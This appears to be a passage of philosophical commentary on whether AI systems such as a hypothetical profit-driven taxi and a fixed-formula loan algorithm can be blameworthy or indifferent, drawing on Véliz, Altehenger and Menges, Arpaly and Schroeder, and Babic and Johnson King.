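Véliz worries that blaming algorithms lets the people who build and use them escape responsibility. Blaming them needn't do this in principle, because a company that sends out a taxi with no goal except profit is itself showing indifference. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming machines can serve many of the purposes of blaming people, such as protesting what happened and starting a conversation about it. But blame can be useful without being deserved, so their argument doesn't settle whether Tesber is indifferent.

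Few philosophers have applied Arpaly and Schroeder's account to machines, and the main attempt uses an imaginary taxi with stipulated desires. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* argues instead that we should take what Strawson called the objective attitude to AI systems, managing them rather than resenting them. It rejects even the limited kind of blame that Altehenger and colleagues have in mind for these systems.

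Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, explain fairness in terms of how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King think that some decision-making algorithms can show such concern, but that Arpaly and Schroeder's account doesn't apply to those algorithms. For example, a bank's program might treat wrongly refusing a loan as twice as bad when the applicant belongs to one group rather than another. The program gives the second group's interests less weight, which looks like a lack of concern. But if it applies a fixed formula and never learns, the reward theory implies that it has no desires to act on, so the indifference belongs to whoever chose the formula.
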